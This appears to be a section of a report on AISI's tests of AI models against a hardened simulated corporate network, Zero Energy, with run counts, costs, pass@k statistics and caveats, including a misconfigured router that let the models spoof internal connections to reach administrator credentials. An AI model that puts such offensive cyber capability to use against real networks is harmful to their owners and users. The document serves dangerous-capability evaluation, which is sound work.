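### Zero Energy

The Last Ones contained a planted route for attackers. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which had no planted route and followed much of the usual advice on defending a network. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. A model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and has to obtain the credentials of an administrator in the research department.

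GPT-6.2 Astra solved this range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved it. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the Critical cyber level.

The count for GPT-6 Astra excludes unfinished runs. If there had been one unfinished run and AISI had counted it as a failure, the average would have fallen to 92%. The pass@2 estimate would still have been 100%, because any two of the 12 runs would have included at least one success.

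Much of the attention went to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run was the best of 12, so the median better indicates what an attacker should expect. Every finished run succeeded, so an attacker would not have had to pay for failed runs.

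Besides the lack of cyber safeguards on the models, several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, and no person or AI system responding to attacks. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

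A mistake in the range also helped the models. A misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. All the runs shared this mistake, so they aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence about a correctly configured network. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that the success probability on this version of the range is above about 74%, but the probability might be lower with the mistake corrected.

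Some of AISI's other choices may have made the models look weaker than they could be. The models might do better with better software around them, a larger budget or help from a skilled person. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### From occasional success to routine success

The difference between the average and pass@k was large on the first range and disappeared on the last.

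| Model | Range | Solved | Average | 95% interval | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% | 92% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% | 100% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% | 92% |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3–45% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 100% | 72–100% | 100% |
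| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 100% | 74–100% | 100% |

*Intervals for the success probability and estimates of pass@5, calculated from the counts.*

When the success probability p rises slightly, pass@k rises by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much as the average does. The gap between the two is largest when that factor falls to 1, which happens at a success probability of about 33% for five attempts, 23% for ten and 4.5% for 100. The average is therefore most misleading at an earlier stage of a model's progress when an attacker can make more attempts.

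On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview went from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten within weeks. An assessor who waited for a success rate above 50% would have been delayed by only those weeks, but that could still matter to a company that needed the time to repair its network.

Three ranges and a handful of models are too few to establish that frequent success always follows rare success so soon. On Zero Energy, AISI's results went straight from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success in every finished run with GPT-6 Astra, the next of the three models. Testing a version from partway through Astra's training might have revealed a period of occasional success. Without such a test, pass@k would have given no more warning than the average, because both were zero for GPT-5.6 Sol.
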